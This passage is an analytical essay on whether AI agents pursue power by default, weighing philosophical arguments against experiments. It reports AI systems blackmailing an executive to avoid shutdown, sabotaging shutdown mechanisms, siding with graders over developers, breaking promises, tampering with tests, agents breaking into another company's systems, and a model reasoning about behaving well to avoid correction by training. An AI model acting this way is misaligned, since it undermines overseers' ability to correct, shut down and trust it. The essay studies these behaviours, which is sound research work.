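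In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the idea of convergence. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results, where each result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A running machine can usually do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got if it were off. It can usually bring about other results too, so survival tends to give it more power. Unlike the theorem about random rewards, this argument doesn't depend on how many end states there are.

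But most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, one kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

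| Agent's goal | Expected score if it can rule one outcome out | Expected score if it can make one outcome more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every outcome but one scores 1, the other 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Only one outcome scores 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the one outcome it considers bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants to bring about the one outcome it considers good. Predicting which kind of power a machine would choose requires knowing something about its goals.

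The difficulty disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with such power, so agents with very different goals would be tempted to seek it, unless that meant giving up a great deal or they already expected to get nearly everything they wanted. If machines have many rivals, none can get close to absolute power, and trying is dangerous, convergence predicts much less about what they will do.

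This makes Hawkins's point about commandeering resources more important than he claimed. He used it to argue that a machine would fail if it tried to take control, but a machine that can predict its failure also has less reason to try. Limits on what any one system controls would therefore reduce the incentive to take control as well as the danger, as long as the limits hold and the machine predicts that they will.

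### Goals that escape the argument

The argument is weakest for goals that concern only the near future. Suppose a machine can give up 0.1 units of reward now to protect a reward of 1 that will arrive in 100 steps. If it values each step at 99% of the one before, the future reward is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so it will make the trade. At 90% per step, the future reward is worth about 0.00003, so it won't. AI researchers call the second machine myopic. It has little reason to plan for its own survival, but it would also be bad at building a Mars colony, because almost everything useful about a colony comes later.

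Bounded goals also help, though not automatically. LeCun was right that a robot with the goal of bringing one cup of coffee has no reason to stay on afterwards. But Bostrom points out that even a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources afterwards to recheck its count. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance by a factor of ten. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If there is no penalty for checking, the machine never has a reason to stop. If each check lowers its score by 0.0001, it stops after two. Designers could therefore do a lot to limit this behaviour with a small penalty for effort, provided the machine couldn't find a way to avoid the penalty.

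Other goals concern the machine's own conduct rather than the state of the world. The planner described earlier scores only outcomes, $U(s')$, but designers could also score actions. A machine that wants as few people as possible to lose control of their machines might disable one person's off switch to protect five others, while a machine whose goal is never to disable an off switch would refuse. Tarsney accepts that the most general claims about power fail for preferences of this kind, because a strong enough aversion can outweigh any benefit. He adds that if we know nothing about a machine's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Designers can choose the preferences deliberately, but it is difficult to make the aversion cover everything it should, including persuading a person to disable the switch or building a second machine to do it.

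In his reply to Hawkins, Byrnes lists similar ways to avoid this problem. A machine whose goal is to do whatever its overseer wants might well let people switch it off. So might a machine that can't plan far ahead, has no information about itself, or works only on a narrow task. He thinks each approach has some promise, but that nobody has yet worked out exactly what to specify or how to ensure that a machine has the intended property.

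Like Thorstad, Hawkins could answer that a machine with many goals would be as moderate as most people are. Byrnes agrees that people have conflicting goals and often pursue none. But they sometimes make long-term plans for something they care about strongly, as Hawkins has for decades in trying to understand the brain, and Byrnes thinks that is enough for Russell's argument. He also speculates that a machine able to edit its own connections might not stay moderate. When Byrnes reads about the cramped crates in which some farmers keep pigs, he resolves not to eat pork, but the resolve later fades. If he could edit his own brain, he might make the resolve permanent and delete the desires that competed with it. A machine that did this several times could end up with a single overriding goal.

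People may also build single-minded machines on purpose. Up to some level of ability, a machine whose only goal is to find a better solar cell is probably the best tool for finding one, and a more cautious design would do worse in tests and earn less money. Someone worried about climate change could reasonably decide that the need for solar cells was more urgent than a speculative risk that the machine was more capable than it seemed.

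## What trained AI systems show about unplanned goals

Nobody gave Russell's coffee robot the goal of disabling its microphone, but that robot exists only in a thought experiment. Researchers can test what real systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue. Hawkins holds that designers have to go out of their way to give a machine motives. If that is true of trained systems, they should have only the goals their designers chose.

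An unplanned habit would not be enough to refute Hawkins. GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI explained that while training a "Nerdy" personality it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026), mentions of goblins had already risen by 175% with GPT-5.1. Nobody planned this, but nothing suggests that the model would take steps to bring about more goblins. Psychologists test for goals in rats by checking whether new knowledge about how to get something changes what the animal does in a maze, and the same test applies to AI models.

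### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an early demonstration of an unplanned goal. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end.

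This is goal misgeneralisation, a kind of inner misalignment in which the reward is correct but the system learns to pursue something that coincided with it in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that corrected the mistake without reward information from the new levels.

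Hawkins could reply that the agent had only a habit of running right, and moving the coin doesn't rule that out.

### Siding with the grader

Language models allow a better test, because researchers can change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that aims for high scores will behave just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, separated the two by teaching models that the grader rewarded one thing and people wanted another.

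Researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and academic papers, and fine-tuned models on them. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

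Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model's code has feature $f$ when the model has learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and another party $D$ wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model scores 100 percentage points if it always does what the grader wants, 0 if it ignores both parties, and −100 if it always sides with the other party. Teaching a model only about the grader's preferences would not work, because a model with the goal of pleasing users might infer that users liked whatever the grader liked. Stating the preferences in the prompt was also unreliable. In one such test, a model chose to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

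The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three harmless points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three. Preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

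The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Learned the reverse | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

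The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so it did not learn this from the documents. It mostly kept its word after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators.

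Some versions behaved this way without any fictional documents. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The trend might also arise because later versions absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so are more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and several more, and found none that accounted for the results. Better recall of the documents would probably also have widened the gaps between users, leaders and the law.

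They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It mostly identified the right party, though the models trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to cheat by changing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

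All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking, or may need to last longer than it did for Olmo 3. The documents may also have failed to change what Olmo 3 believed. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents and training many times, warn that such a failure could explain a null result on a new model.

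OpenAI did not set out to make o3 prefer the grader to the company's own leaders, so the results count against Hawkins's stronger claim, that a machine gets only the motives people deliberately build into it. He can still say that a machine gets no motives unless people provide something to steer its learning, because OpenAI did supply a reward. The late version of o3 passes the psychologists' test, because new information about what would earn a high score changed what it did.

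### Why reward-seeking spreads

Training in more varied environments stopped the CoinRun agent from running to the wall, but it may encourage reward-seeking. An agent that runs to the wall loses reward when the coin is somewhere else. A model that correctly works out what its grader rewards scores well in every environment, so adding environments doesn't discourage reward-seeking.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood developed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checked it on several training systems. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

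A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, while working out what the grader wants succeeds in all of them. Each round of training makes whatever works 1% more common relative to everything else. If engineers divide 1,000 rounds equally among $N$ environments, the general strategy gains on the trick by a factor of

$$1.01^{\,1000 - 1000/N}$$

With one environment the factor is 1, so a trick that starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy stays 1,000 times as common. With ten environments the factor is about 7,700, and the general strategy ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare initially. My figures assume that the general strategy works as well as each trick. If guessing what the grader will reward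 takes effort or often goes wrong, the strategy will spread more slowly, or not at all.

For training to strengthen a motive, acting on it must also lead to reward in training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research consider a model that wants a high number in the file where engineers log its rewards. If it pursues that number by passing tests, it also earns training reward, which strengthens the motive. If it edits the file, the training reward stays the same, so the edit does not strengthen the motive. Which motives training strengthens therefore depends partly on what the model is able to do.

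Flawed training environments reward cheating. For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built four games with loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its reward and another in which the model assessed its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Anthropic has studied how far such behaviour spreads beyond the tasks that produced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many tests. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the normal model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on these tasks too by adding a prompt saying it would be graded and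 making a grader clearly visible.

In emergent misalignment, bad conduct spreads to unrelated questions, but here it was limited to grading. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that multi-step scheming to get a high score generally stays within graded tasks, and that only reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, carry over into ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten calls this very slightly reassuring. But an agent could easily treat an ordinary job as a graded one, because programmers run automated tests on nearly everything they write and companies set numerical targets.

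In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

### Blackmail at a fictional company

A model can pursue a high score without trying to preserve itself. Researchers have tested for self-preservation more directly, mostly by putting models in situations where somebody is about to switch them off.

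Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports tests on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was Alex, an AI at a company called Summit Bridge. It had a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. From the emails it learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans could by itself cause harmful behaviour.

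Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, but the scenario was very artificial. A handful of emails presented the threat and the means of blackmail together, and the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might produce blackmail because it fits a familiar plot.

The researchers tried to check whether Claude was only playing along with a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was playing along, but less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers did not control which trials Claude would consider real. Whatever made it more likely to blackmail the executive in some trials might also have made it less likely to mention a test. At the time,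 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, ran a simpler test. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), models worked through easy maths problems on a computer after a warning that it might shut down before they had finished. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on working. Palisade tried increasingly strong instructions to allow the shutdown, ending with one that put this above "literally any other instruction". This reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

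Researchers at Google DeepMind then studied how Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in the same environment. They concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated explicitly in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting. The same clarifications worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's strongest instruction also put shutdown first, so small differences in wording presumably matter a good deal.

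In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader doubted that ambiguity was the best explanation. The reader thought a model might well realise that staying on is useful for many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit order. Another participant distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. This participant thought the results fitted the narrow form and gave little evidence for the general one.

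This distinction seems right, but Russell's argument relies only on the narrow form, since his coffee robot also resists only to finish its job. DeepMind's result therefore does not refute him, although Gemini does differ from the robot in an important way. The robot's evaluator counts only coffee, so no wording of an order would make it stop. Gemini stopped when the order was clear, so following instructions must have had some influence on its behavior.

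Palisade's later work makes it harder to attribute all shutdown resistance to unclear instructions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models differed greatly, and some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in as many as 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

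A settled desire to survive shouldn't depend much on which part of the prompt contains an instruction, so that result counts against the models having one. But an explicit ban should have cleared up any confusion about what they were allowed to do. Most likely, training has given some models a strong tendency to finish tasks, which sometimes overrides instructions to accept shutdown. A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* expected no sharp line between resisting shutdown to finish one task and a more general goal of self-preservation, and thought the first was a short-sighted precursor of the second. That could be right, particularly if developers train models on longer and longer tasks, but the shutdown tests don't establish it.

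### A model that reasons about its own training

An agent that wants to keep its goals has reason to avoid training as well as shutdown, since training can change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), an Apollo Research report from October 2026, found that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai sometimes reasons about how training could change it. For example, the model considered that if it did something bad now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. They had not tried to produce such reasoning, and it occurred in environments that did not mention training or future models.

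In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over, and so avoid correction. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes keeping one's final goals, and GLM-5.3's behavior is perhaps the closest a trained model has come to pursuing that goal without prompting.

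The researchers' best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. A model that thinks hard about what its grader wants is already thinking about training, so it could easily go on to consider what training will do to it. Its training text probably also included published research on AI systems that fake good behaviour, and the model may have picked up the idea there. Both explanations could be true, because reinforcement learning can strengthen an idea that a model first learned from text. The reasoning appeared only occasionally, and a few transcripts can't show how much it affects the model's behaviour overall.

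### Role-play and reasoning

Some alarming behaviour is just imitation, as when a pretrained model continues a ransom note. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which a user addressed Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" and complained of having to worship it. Copilot replied that it was the user's master and threatened torture. It was continuing in character as the tyrannical machine the message described, not acting on a plan to rule anyone. Microsoft later patched the problem.

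Imitation could explain much of the blackmail, but it explains less well why o3 sided more and more with its grader. All four versions came from the same pretrained model, so any role learned from human text should have been available to the early version too. Something about the reinforcement learning caused the increase. It might have strengthened a character o3 could already play, such as a student who cares only about marks, but even then, training would have selected that character because it earned reward.

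Role-play and real instrumental reasoning can also occur together. The models at Summit Bridge had to connect the affair with the planned shutdown and act before the afternoon deadline, which is means-end reasoning even if the desire to survive belonged to a character. A goal that comes from a role should disappear in situations that don't suggest the role, while a lasting goal would still influence the model. Behaviour in the blackmail and shutdown tests changed so much with the circumstances that the tests are weak evidence for a lasting goal of survival.

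The evidence for score-seeking is much stronger. It comes from measurements before and after training, and models often show this behaviour without being given an elaborate scenario. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists familiar examples, such as writing code that recognises particular tests and playing down problems with the work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to a motive to do well in training and evaluations. Such a motive is less dramatic than a plan to escape, but an agent that wants a high score has a reason to interfere with the scoring once it can.

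### From language models to machines with a separate evaluator

Hawkins could object that none of these systems is built the way he recommends. A language model's knowledge and motives are stored in one network, and reinforcement learning changes both, whereas LeCun's design keeps the world model separate from a fixed intrinsic cost. How much the results matter for machines with this separation depends on which process caused the behaviour.

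An AI built on a learned world model would mostly not imitate human characters as language models do. A robot that learned about the world from video and touch would have no stories about treacherous computers to act out. It would also lack the good habits that language models learn from human writing and from training on instructions. Gemini accepted shutdown when its instructions were clear, but a planner would accept it only if its cost module or guardrails covered such orders.

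Goal misgeneralisation could partly carry over to LeCun's design. Suppose engineers used it to build a CoinRun player, with an intrinsic cost that falls when the character touches the coin and a planner that looks ten steps ahead. If the coin was always next to the wall in training, the trainable critic would learn that being near the wall predicts a low cost. If the engineers then moved the coin, the planner would still collect it when it was within ten steps, because the world model would predict the touch. If the coin was further away, the planner would rely on the critic and send the character to the wall.

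A world model like V-JEPA 2, which learned without any reward, has not gone through the process that made o3 favour its grader. But a planner with a cost module aims at a score from the start, which o3 had to learn to do. If the module judged a room by its camera image, the plan with the lowest cost might be to cover the camera with a picture of a tidy room. Separate parts do let engineers read the intrinsic cost directly, whereas Højmark and colleagues had to write thousands of fictional documents to find out whose preferences o3 followed. The critic's learned values would still need a test of that kind.

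Instrumental reasoning should carry over most directly to an AI built on a learned world model, because it needs only a goal, a planner and a model that predicts what will interfere with the goal. Language models that resist shutdown to finish maths problems are a rough and inconsistent example. A machine that planned explicitly might resist shutdown more reliably if its evaluator scored only task completion.

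Monty can't yet provide much evidence either way. Its developers plan to add reinforcement learning, and they could then repeat the CoinRun experiment by moving the target they had rewarded Monty for reaching and watching where Monty went.
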